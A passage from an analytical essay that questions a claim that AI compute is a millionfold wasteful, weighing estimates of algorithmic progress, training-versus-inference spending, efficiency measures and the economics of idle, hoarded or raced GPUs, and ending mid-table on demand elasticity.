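Trask's 5/7 fits OpenAI's 2024 spending only if "training" includes experiments and other research as well as final runs. Even then, it is a rough figure. Epoch AI added a reported $3 billion for training to an estimated $2 billion for research to get its $5 billion for research and development. The reports gave $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread that cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the figure. The reported figures came from documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so they were partly projections.

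The share of compute used for research and training has since fallen. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's cloud spending at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and says the 2025 compute was divided roughly evenly between research and inference. If spending followed the same split, research spending grew from $5 billion to about $8 billion, and inference spending from $1.8 billion to about the same amount. Ending all research and training in 2025 would then have cut the company's compute by a factor of about 2, compared with Trask's figure of 3.5.

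Even a factor of 2 may be too high for OpenAI's models as a whole. These figures probably leave out the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, which Epoch AI thinks could have amounted to as much as 25% of OpenAI's own compute. Counting them as inference would lower the factor to 1.7. Anthropic's factor was above 2, because it spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training.

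These are all shares of spending. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because researchers wait between runs and some jobs fail. Research therefore probably accounts for a smaller share of the arithmetic done in training and experiments than of the money spent on them.

### What does human learning suggest?

People learn language from far less text than models do, which suggests that much better training methods may exist. Children are exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, according to the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text. That makes 40 to 140 million words by the age of 20. Llama 3 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is roughly 100,000 times as many.

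The gap in compute is smaller and much less certain. Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would probably be enough to do what a brain does, and thought 10¹⁵ more likely than not to suffice. Twenty years is 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds. The table compares the resulting totals with Llama 3 and with the two larger training runs used earlier to estimate shares of the world's chips:

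| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Total over 20 years | Llama 3 ÷ brain | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run ÷ brain | 2.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP run ÷ brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 6,000 | 80,000 | 360,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 60 | 800 | 3,600 |
| 10¹⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.6 | 8 | 36 |

The ratio comes near a million only when the largest training run is compared with the lowest brain estimate, and the model and the person end up with different abilities. A language model stores far more facts than any 20-year-old knows and can write in dozens of languages. A person can learn a new job from a few weeks of practice, has spent 20 years seeing and touching things, and began with a brain shaped by evolution. Counting part of evolution as training would make the human total much higher.

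The comparison with the brain doesn't support a large saving on inference, where most of Trask's factor of a million would have to come from. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute with a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second uses 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per word. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 10¹¹. The brain does many other things during speech, and a model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, but by this estimate the brain still uses about 4,000 times as much compute per word, and 40 times as much even at 10¹³ FLOP per second.

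### Estimates of the remaining room

Some researchers still expect very large gains. Davidson and Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* in 2025. They estimated that once AI can do all AI research by itself, software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient (6 to 16 orders of magnitude) before reaching its limits.

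This is the best published support for a number as large as Trask's, but it concerns what research might eventually discover. Davidson and Houlden rely partly on the comparison with human learning, so their estimate shares its uncertainty. The top of their range is ten billion times the bottom. Their estimate also doesn't depend on the methods Trask relies on. Software could improve a millionfold through methods nobody has thought of yet, even if distillation and continual learning never save more than they do now.

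## How can compute productivity be measured?

Compute productivity is the output per unit of compute, so any measurement of it depends on what counts as output. Published estimates of the yearly improvement in AI training efficiency range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold. The estimates differ partly because researchers choose different outputs, and partly because a better method can save more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

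### Choosing an output

Suppose a company replaces an old model with a new one and runs it for a day on the same chips. The new model uses fewer parameters per token, so it generates twice as many tokens. It also reasons at length, so each attempt at a problem takes 20,000 tokens instead of 5,000. It solves 80% of problems instead of 40%, and competition has cut the price per million tokens from $10 to $4.

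| Output per day | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 billion | 20 billion | × 2 |
| Problems attempted | 2 million | 1 million | × 0.5 |
| Problems solved | 800,000 | 800,000 | × 1 |
| Revenue | $100,000 | $80,000 | × 0.8 |

Compute productivity has doubled, halved, stayed the same or fallen by a fifth, depending on the row of the table. Tokens are probably the least informative measure of output, because a token from a large model takes more compute than one from a small model and may be worth more. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide demand could be from 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, but it doesn't know the average size of the models people are using.

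The table leaves out problems that the old model could never solve. For those, productivity rises from zero, so the gain can't be expressed as a ratio. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore separates efficiency, which is output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models.

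People who study training usually hold either the loss or a benchmark score fixed, and their results also depend on which benchmark they choose. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Over that period, progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and by a factor of 11 on a test of hard mathematics. Skills that nobody tries to improve may even get worse. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, suggests that Llama 2 probably knows more than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008.

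### When does ten times the efficiency mean ten times the productivity?

Trask writes that "a 10x increase in efficiency means a 10x increase in compute productivity". This is true by definition if the output is a fixed result, such as an answer of a given quality, and the saving applies to all the compute counted. A company that needs a tenth of the compute for each answer can produce ten times as many answers on the same chips.

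The gain is smaller if the saving applies to only part of the compute. A company that splits its compute equally between training and inference, and makes only its training ten times more efficient, still needs 55% of its original compute, so its productivity rises by a factor of 1.8.

A company could also spend the saving on a better model instead of more answers. Trask seems to mean this, because he makes the remark while discussing scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its training compute. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times more training compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by about 2.2. A model that scored 50% would then score 69%, or 1.4 times as much. Whether that improvement is worth more than ten times as many answers from the old model depends on the work.

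### Compute-equivalent gain

The standard measure of progress in training is the compute-equivalent gain. This is the number of times more compute an old method needs to match a new one. Measuring it takes four steps:

1. Train models of several sizes with each method, and record their loss and the compute they took.
2. For each method, keep the runs with the lowest loss for their compute and fit a curve through them.
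3. Choose a loss, and read from each curve how much compute that method needs to reach it.
4. Divide the old method's compute by the new method's.

The gain is the horizontal distance between the curves when compute is plotted on the x-axis with a base-10 logarithmic scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this for the largest change in language models of the past decade. Until about 2017, developers mostly used LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. They then switched to transformers. The researchers trained small models of both types, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and fitted these curves, where *C* is the training compute in FLOP:

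- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × *C*^−0.067
- modern transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × *C*^−0.093

The 1.9 is the irreducible loss. It reflects how unpredictable the text itself is, so no model can remove it. Solving both formulas for *C* gives the compute each method needs:

| Loss | LSTM | Transformer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 11 |
| 3.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 62 |
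| 2.9 | 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1,100 |

The gain grows because the exponents differ. Halving the part of the loss above 1.9 takes about 1,700 times more compute with a transformer and 31,000 times more with an LSTM, so the gain grows 18-fold with each halving. If both exponents were −0.093, the gain would be the same in every row.

Even at a stated scale, the figure depends on which method is given that amount of compute. By these formulas, a transformer needs 365 times less compute to match the loss of an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but an LSTM needs 3,600 times more to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Only the first row of the table is within the range of the experiments, and the last row extrapolates the LSTM curve by almost seven powers of ten.

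### Where did a 22,000-fold gain come from?

The best-known estimate of progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They analysed several hundred language models released between 2012 and 2023 and calculated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a gain of nearly three times a year, or about 22,000-fold over the period.

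Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual improvements behind that number. In ablation experiments, they reversed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. A newer activation function (the formula that shapes each unit's output) reduced it by about 15%, and a better method of encoding each token's position in the text reduced it by about 31%. Changing the learning rate schedule made almost no difference.

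The improvements also overlapped. When four of them were reversed one by one, multiplying their separate effects gave a combined factor of 3.55, but reversing all four together gave a factor of only 1.33. The researchers compare this to fitting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would run worse than a real Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine. Trask's calculation multiplies separate savings in the same way, although that method failed here.

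The improvements tested at small scale came to a combined factor of 7.9 over an LSTM. Multiplying this by estimates from other research for mixture of experts (2), better data (3) and better tokenizers, which split text into tokens (1.6), gives about 76. That leaves a gap of around 290-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to two changes that matter more at larger scales: the switch to transformers and a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised putting most additional compute into more parameters. Two years later, DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers gives a gain of 352 and the correction a gain of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the amount they use for 2023. (The 352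 is below the 3,600 above because it refers to an early transformer with the older balance of parameters and text.) Other improvements add a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The two changes account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale.

The total is very uncertain. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. The total also includes the gain from mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that other researchers found larger gains that also grow with compute, including the sevenfold saving in the experiments on Ling models. Using these larger gains would raise the total and make even more of it depend on scale.

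Measured efficiency gains depend as much on the baseline as on the scale. A series of ever larger transformers with mixture of experts becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs. Its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of 2 under the assumptions of Gundlach and colleagues, so it shows no progress against that baseline.

Progress might continue even if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares algorithmic progress to total factor productivity, the part of economic growth not explained by more labour or capital. Both are residuals, meaning what is left after counting the measured inputs. The paper suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because their runs kept getting larger. With a fixed supply of compute, they might have put more effort into improving small ones.

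### The dispute over steady progress

Byrnes (2026) used these results to argue against the idea that algorithmic progress is steadily exponential, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He imagines that developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the size of their training runs. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs would keep growing, and he argues that Ho's method would record this as new algorithmic progress every year. He estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from transformers and the Chinchilla correction, come to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year.

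Byrnes also disputes a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about fourfold a year, because he suspects it counts some gains twice. Suppose a laboratory buys more chips, and its MFU falls from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. They may call this a 1.5-fold gain, but anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% would be counting that gain twice.

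In the most detailed reply to the post, a commenter wrote that Gundlach and colleagues tested about half a dozen improvements, while the field has produced more than 40, including a training method called Muon that alone cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 2. The commenter also compared three families of models. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two families from 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense test. Byrnes answered that Gopher had about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could explain the difference. Gopher was also the oldest of the three, which makes it odd evidence for steady progress over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* stops in 2023, one of its authors added, as does Ho's paper, so neither covers several of the methods on the commenter's list.

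The reply shows that the list of tested improvements is incomplete, but not that the missing ones add up to a threefold gain every year. Byrnes accepted some of the criticism and raised his estimate from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of 10. Another commenter doubted that Ho's method makes the mistake, because comparing models of similar size from different years should show whether methods improved.

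In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho largely accepts the point about scale, writing that almost all existing estimates, including his own, were misleading because they ignored scale and better data. He also cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the 2024 estimate could be up to nine times too fast because it assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time. Yet Ho's new best guess is higher than his old one, at about a tenfold improvement in efficiency a year once later training stages are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

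Ho sees a problem with his own estimate of a tenfold gain each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, but the two models' algorithms aren't different enough to make that plausible. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent methods explain most of the gain, but he isn't sure their effects are large enough.

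### Newer estimates

Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the role of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest scale, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

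Multiplying those two factors gives 44. But when they compared the 2019 recipe and data with the 2025 recipe and data, the gain was a factor of 1.57 a year, or only 15 over six years, so the separate savings again multiplied to more than the measured total. Patel and Han warn that larger models may benefit less from careful filtering because they can also learn from mediocre text. They also note that many of the improved recipes helped mainly by keeping large training runs stable, which an experiment with small models can't measure.

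At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates catch-up progress of 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025. The estimate comes from a line drawn through the models that had used the least training compute so far to reach a given level on a benchmark index. It includes developers catching up with what others had already achieved. Such lines often rest on only a few models, which can produce absurd results. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 244 million times.

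| Estimate | Period | Fixed result | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Ten easy tests, 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss, compared with an LSTM | 2.1 |
| Ho, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Prediction of text | about 3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2023–2024 | MMLU-Pro | about 3.5 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2023–2024 | Hard mathematics | about 4.4 |
| Ho, 2026 | Recent | Overall capability | 10 |
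| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Benchmark index | 16–60 |

(The yearly rates for Mertens and colleagues assume 1.6 years between the middle of their first period and the middle of their last.)

The high estimates all use benchmarks, which developers can train for. Some models also owe their scores to compute that the estimates leave out. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times more efficiently than small developers, compared with only 2.3 times for DeepSeek. Microsoft is known for small models trained on text generated by larger models. The study's formula for compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, leaves out the compute used to generate that text.

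Models also vary widely around the average. After allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile turned compute into benchmark performance 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th. A comparison of two hand-picked models can therefore show almost any gain up to that size, even if there was no progress over time.

### Prices

Prices are easier to observe than FLOP, and they cover inference, which the estimates above mostly don't. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a test, which avoids treating a cheap but long-winded model as a bargain. They then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell among the models that offered the best value:

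| Test | All models | Open models | Open models, after hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3 times a year | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7 | – | – |

Profit margins distort the first column. Anyone can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to its cost. On the mathematics test, prices fell 2.5 times faster each year for all models than for open ones, and the researchers attribute such differences to shrinking margins. They then divided the rate for open models by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware, which left an algorithmic gain of about 3 times a year. The 90% ranges are wide, at roughly 1.5 to 7 for science and 1.4 to 8 for mathematics. The programming data are too sparse to show whether prices fell at all.

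This figure resembles Ho's 2024 estimate, but as Byrnes points out, one concerns inference and the other training. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) similarly warns about comparing a rate of algorithmic progress with a fall in the cost of using AI. The 3 also isn't purely a reduction in arithmetic, because a provider's price can fall when it serves more users in each batch, even if the FLOP per token stay the same.

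Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the price decline. As the largest models improve, they become better teachers, so a smaller student can reach a given score. A commenter objected that distillation should bring a single jump, after which small models improve only as fast as their teachers. Both can be right, because if students improve as fast as their teachers, smaller and smaller students will reach any fixed score. In that case, part of the saving on inference depends on training ever larger teachers, and the price of running the student may not cover the cost of that training.

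The price of reaching a given score also fell unevenly, by 31-fold a year for the highest range of science scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer.

Trask credits software with an efficiency gain of about 86% a year, so the same result needs about a seventh of the compute it needed a year earlier. At that rate, a millionfold saving would take about seven years. It would take nearly 13 years if efficiency tripled each year, and 31 if it grew 1.57 times a year, which is Patel and Han's figure. None of these trends is guaranteed to continue that long.

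### The cost of training GPT-2

Another way to measure progress is to train a new model to match an old one and compare the costs. In early 2019, training GPT-2 took OpenAI a week and cost about $43,000. In early 2026, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, which cost $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600, or by half every nine months.

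Byrnes suggests this gain could break down into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software that suits the chips better, and 8 for better data. These are guesses, but they show how a single price can combine hardware, utilisation and algorithms. Without the cheaper hardware, the gain would be about 100-fold. Nanochat's training text is carefully selected educational material, which suits tests of knowledge and reasoning, whereas GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

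Comparisons also mislead when different models share a name. Trask mentions that Karpathy trained GPT-2 for $20 in 2024, but that was the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, while OpenAI's full model had 1.5 billion. Comparing that $20 with the $73 in 2026 would wrongly suggest that training had become more expensive.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, engineers have competed since May 2024 to train that smallest version as quickly as possible. The contest fixes the training data and the loss to reach, so nobody can win by choosing easier tests. Record times include gains in utilisation, though, and one entry became 9% faster just by updating a software library. Later records have brought smaller improvements than early ones, and a trick that works for a model this small may not help a large one.

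### Energy and other resources

*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) divides a model's accuracy by the power it uses. For models that run on personal computers and similar devices, this ratio rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025. Excluding gains from better hardware, the rise was about 3.1-fold, according to *The Price of Progress*.

Accuracy per watt can favour a worse system. A model that answers 50% of questions correctly at 10 watts scores 5 points per watt, while one that answers 90% correctly at 20 watts scores 4.5. Power also leaves out time. If the first model takes 60 seconds per answer and the second takes 10, they use 600 and 200 joules per answer. The first needs 1,200 joules per correct answer and the second about 222. Energy per correct answer would be a better measure for most purposes, if the questions are equally hard.

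McCoy, Wu and Butzin-Dozier (2025), in *AI Progress Should Be Measured by Capability-Per-Resource, Not Scale Alone*, propose a more general ratio, the improvement in performance divided by the additional resource used, which could be chip-hours, energy or memory. A developer would track this ratio during training and stop when it stayed below a chosen threshold. McCoy et al. report that roughly the last seventh of the compute used to train LLaMA 65B, an early model from Meta, lowered its loss by less than 0.01.

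This is a sensible rule for deciding when to stop a training run, but a poor way to compare finished models. Early training brings the fastest improvement, so a barely trained model can have the best ratio of performance to resources. In the paper's hypothetical case, training only some of the parameters on only some of the data keeps 72% of the performance with 6% of the resources. That is 12 times as much performance per unit of resource, but the partly trained model may be useless if the task requires more than 72% of the full performance.

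### What a report of a gain should state

McCoy and colleagues ask developers to publish the score and the total resources as well as the ratio, and *The Price of Progress* asks evaluators to publish prices and token counts. A reader needs five pieces of information to interpret a claimed gain. The table applies them to the middle row of the LSTM comparison and to Trask's million:

| | Transformer compared with LSTM | Trask's million-fold claim |
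|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Predicting the next token of web text | Whatever current AI does |
| **Quality** | A loss of 3.9 | The same result, with no test named |
| **Compute counted** | FLOP of the final training run, without the search for good settings | Spending on training and inference |
| **Baseline** | A one-layer LSTM | GPT-3 for some savings, DeepSeek for others |
| **Scale** | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the LSTM, extrapolated from smaller runs | Not stated |
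| **Gain** | 62 | 140,000 to 5.46 billion |

If a model learned from a larger one, its compute should include a share of the larger model's training compute and the compute used to generate the larger model's answers. If the report gives a price instead of FLOP, it should also state the date, the hardware and whether the seller was making a profit.

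## When is low use of compute waste, and when is it a constraint?

Trask treats every gain in efficiency as proof of earlier waste, so a tenfold gain makes the old version 90% waste, and a second tenfold gain makes it 99%. His rule amounts to

waste = 1 − 1 ÷ later gain

Whether low use of compute counts as waste depends on when we judge it. If AI becomes ten times more efficient every year, a program that nobody can improve today will count as 90% waste next year and 99.9999% waste in six years. A million-fold claim of this kind would eventually be true of any technology that kept improving, so it doesn't show whether anyone ran their chips badly.

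### Falling short of the frontier and moving it

Economists avoid this problem by comparing producers with what was possible at the time. The method goes back to a 1957 paper by Michael Farrell of Cambridge, who measured what Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell (2004), in *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement*, describe as the avoidance of wasted resources. His benchmark was the best-practice frontier, the most that anyone could obtain from given inputs with the methods known at the time:

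technical efficiency = output obtained ÷ output on the frontier from the same inputs

Farrell distinguished this from allocative efficiency, which means choosing the right mix of inputs given their prices. A laboratory could write perfect software for its chips and still spend too much on chips and too little on researchers.

The Malmquist index extends the comparison over time. In the form that Førsund (2015), in *Productivity Interpretations of the Farrell Efficiency Measures and the Malmquist Index*, explains, it divides a change in productivity into two factors:

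change in productivity = catching up × frontier shift

Catching up is the change in a producer's technical efficiency. The frontier shift is the change in the best that anyone could do. Suppose a laboratory gets 50 units of output per unit of compute when 100 is possible, and a year later gets 400 when 500 is possible:

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's output per unit of compute | 50 | 400 | × 8 |
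| Best possible output per unit of compute | 100 | 500 | × 5 |
| Technical efficiency | 50% | 80% | × 1.6 |

The eightfold gain is a 1.6-fold gain from catching up multiplied by a fivefold gain from new methods. By Trask's rule, 87.5% of the first year's compute was waste, because the laboratory could later do the same work with an eighth as much. By the frontier measure, 50% was waste, because the best method known in the first year would have needed 50 units of compute for every 100 the laboratory used. A year later the best method needs only 10 units, but nobody could have saved those other 40 in the first year.

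Trask's rule can also miss waste. If the laboratory stays at 50 units of output while 100 remains possible, there is no later gain, so the rule does not count this as waste, although the frontier measure still gives 50%.

Growth can come almost entirely from either factor. *Productivity Growth, Technical Progress, and Efficiency Change in Industrialized Countries* (Fare, Grosskopf and colleagues, 1994) covers 17 countries from 1979 to 1988. All of the productivity growth in the United States came from the frontier shift. Japan's productivity grew fastest, and almost half of that growth came from catching up.

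Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, applied the index to AI models:

| Period | Catching up | Frontier shift | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to early 2024 | 0.73 | 2.91 | 2.13 |
| Early 2024 to late 2024 | 0.99 | 4.13 | 4.11 |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

The table shows how Du's method works, but it is poor evidence about wasted compute. Read literally, it would contradict Trask's rule, since the gains came from moving the frontier while sellers on average fell further behind it. But Du's input is the price of tokens, not compute, and his output is a quality score from 0 to 100. Only two of the 318 models he compared in March 2026 are on the frontier, both at one cent per million tokens. By that standard Anthropic's models are 4% efficient, mostly because they are expensive and solving harder problems adds little to a score capped at 100. It is also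 hard to believe that the frontier stood still in 2025, when other researchers found that the price of reaching a given science score was falling about fivefold a year.

Measuring the frontier would be difficult even with data on compute, because laboratories keep many of their methods secret. Førsund adds that a frontier based on the newest technology can make the short-run potential look too large. For example, a company that owns H100s can't match a rival's GB300s until it replaces its chips. He also quotes the economists who introduced the split into two factors in 1982 as calling it "somewhat artificial".

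A recent case from OpenAI is hard to classify. In July 2026 the company used its model GPT-5.6 Sol to speed up the software that runs its models. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Sol found work that the system could precompute, skip or do in parallel. Engineers had known all three techniques for years, so the speed-up looks like catching up with known practice. But it could also count as a new method, because finding every place to apply them took scarce expert labour until a model could do it.

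OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) says the company was passing on such gains by cutting the price of its small Luna model by 80%, three weeks after launch. If the cut reflected only compute savings, Trask's rule would count 80% of the compute Luna used in those weeks as waste. But the cut probably reflected competition too. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that American laboratories were trying to keep customers who were switching to cheaper Chinese models.

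### Four causes of low use

A useful test for waste is whether the operator could have done better at the time, with known methods, at a lower total cost. The total has to include engineers' time, delays and lost customers as well as chips. The test takes a different form for each of the main causes of low use:

| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable error | GPUs run all night for a service that nobody uses at night | Would a known fix have cost less than the compute it saved? |
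| Physical limit | A chip waits for its memory while writing one person's answer | Could any program do the same job faster on the same chip? |
| Spare capacity | Chips stand ready for a busy hour or a breakdown | Would giving them up have saved more than the resulting shortages cost? |
| Speed bought with compute | A laboratory pays more to finish training sooner | Was the time gained worth less than the extra compute? |

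Low use is waste if the answer is yes, except in the second row. A yes there only rules out a physical limit, so the case is then judged by the question in the first row.

**Avoidable error** is the clearest kind of waste, but fixing it takes engineers' time. If an engineer needs a month to make a program 10% faster, the savings will quickly cover the engineer's salary if the program runs on 10,000 chips, but may never cover it on ten. A small company can therefore be right to leave a flaw that a large laboratory should fix. As AI takes over more of this work, more flaws become worth fixing.

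*Inference economics of language models* (2025) suggests that competition had already removed most of the avoidable waste from some services. It compared the speeds and prices that companies offered for two versions of Llama 3 with a simple model of the best achievable speeds and costs. The fastest services that used Nvidia chips reached at least half of the model's maximum speed, and their prices appeared to be less than twice the cost of renting the GPUs.

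**Physical limits** depend on what one holds fixed, such as the number of users. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model, an H100 could generate at most 203 tokens per second for one user, or about 5,100 per second in total for 122 users. If a company has only one user at a time and its program generates 150 tokens per second, it reaches 74% of the limit for one user, but 3% of what the chip could produce with a full batch.

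Førsund's framework measures the effect of size separately, as scale efficiency. The company's size limits it to 4% of the chip's best output, and it achieves 74% of that, or about 3% overall. Better programming could recover only the missing 26% of what its size allows. To recover the rest, the company would need more users, or would have to give up its own chip and buy tokens from a service that batches many companies' requests. If privacy rules or the need for a special model prevent it from using such a service, the low figure reflects a real constraint.

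Operators need **spare capacity** because, as Du points out, nobody can store tokens for later, so they have to own or rent enough chips for the busiest hour. If a service needs 1,000 chips for four hours a day and 300 for the other twenty, average use of the chips can't exceed 42%.

An extra chip is worth keeping as long as

chance that it is needed × value of the work lost without it > cost of the chip

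The cloud company Nebius charges $4.50 an hour for an H100 from October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. If a company would lose $45 in sales for each hour it needed a chip and didn't have one, it should keep the chip even if it needs it only slightly more than 10% of the time and leaves it idle for the rest.

Some work can wait, though. *DeServe* (2025) notes that OpenAI charges half price for requests it can take up to 24 hours to answer, which lets it process them when demand is low. Leaving chips idle overnight is waste if customers would pay more for such work than the extra electricity and administration would cost.

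**Speed bought with compute** can also pass the test if the delivery date counts as part of the result, because a slower, cheaper run can't then produce the same result. In Trask's example, spending $100 million instead of $10 million shortens a training run from eight months to three, at a cost of $18 million for each month saved. That isn't much for a leading laboratory, since Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for one data centre.

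If chips cost the same per hour in both cases, the faster run in this example uses about 27 times as many chips to finish 2.7 times sooner. Ordinary parallel training is far more efficient than that. Nvidia's engineers tripled the number of chips in a large run and kept 98% of the speed per chip. Most of the $90 million must therefore pay for something else, such as starting before researchers have found a cheaper method. If nobody knows that method yet, the extra compute is needed to avoid waiting for it, and the frontier measure doesn't count that compute as waste.

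### Rational for each firm, wasteful for all

Every company can pass the test while the industry as a whole uses far more compute than it needs. For example, Blockworks reports that Cast AI blames the low GPU use it measured mainly on hoarding. Good GPUs are scarce and slow to arrive, so companies order more than they expect to use. They keep the surplus because other companies are hoarding too, and a chip they release may not be available when they want it back.

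Suppose ten companies each need 100 chips 90% of the time and 200 chips 10% of the time, and their busy periods are unrelated. If each keeps 200, they hold 2,000 chips and use 55% of them on average. A shared pool of 1,400 would be enough 99.8% of the time, and average use would rise to 79%. But a company that gave up 100 chips with no pool to draw on would run short 10% of the time. Pooling would save less if the companies were all busy during the same office hours.

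Racing has a similar structure. Take Trask's two training budgets and suppose that the first laboratory to finish earns $300 million, with an equal split if two finish together. The table shows one laboratory's profit:

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory waits** | $140 million | −$10 million |
| **Laboratory races** | $200 million | $50 million |

Each earns more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and earn $50 million instead of $140 million. Together they spend an extra $180 million, and neither gets ahead. But users get the models five months sooner, which may be worth more to them than $180 million, so even this spending may not be a waste for society.

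This is the best defence of Trask's broad use of "waste", because it explains how competent laboratories could keep spending too much. But it supports only small factors. Racing multiplies compute by ten in his example, and hoarding multiplies the number of chips by 1.4 in the example above.

### Would greater efficiency reduce the demand for chips?

Trask compares the growth in GPU demand to buying a furnace twice as big every year for a house with its windows open. Once better software reduces the waste, demand can collapse, and such software can spread within days. The usual objection is the Jevons paradox, in which people respond to something becoming cheaper by using so much more of it that they may consume more of the underlying resource.

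Which of these happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly use responds to price. Suppose AI becomes *g* times more efficient and sellers pass on the whole saving, so that the price falls by a factor of *g*. People then buy *g*^*e* times as much output, and each unit takes 1/*g* as much compute. The demand for compute changes by a factor of

*g*^*e* ÷ *g* = *g*^(*e* − 1)

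| Elasticity | Compute demand after a tenfold gain | After a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 0.1 | × 0.000001 |
| 0.5 | × 0.32 | × 0.001 |
| 0.9 | × 0.79 | × 0.25 |
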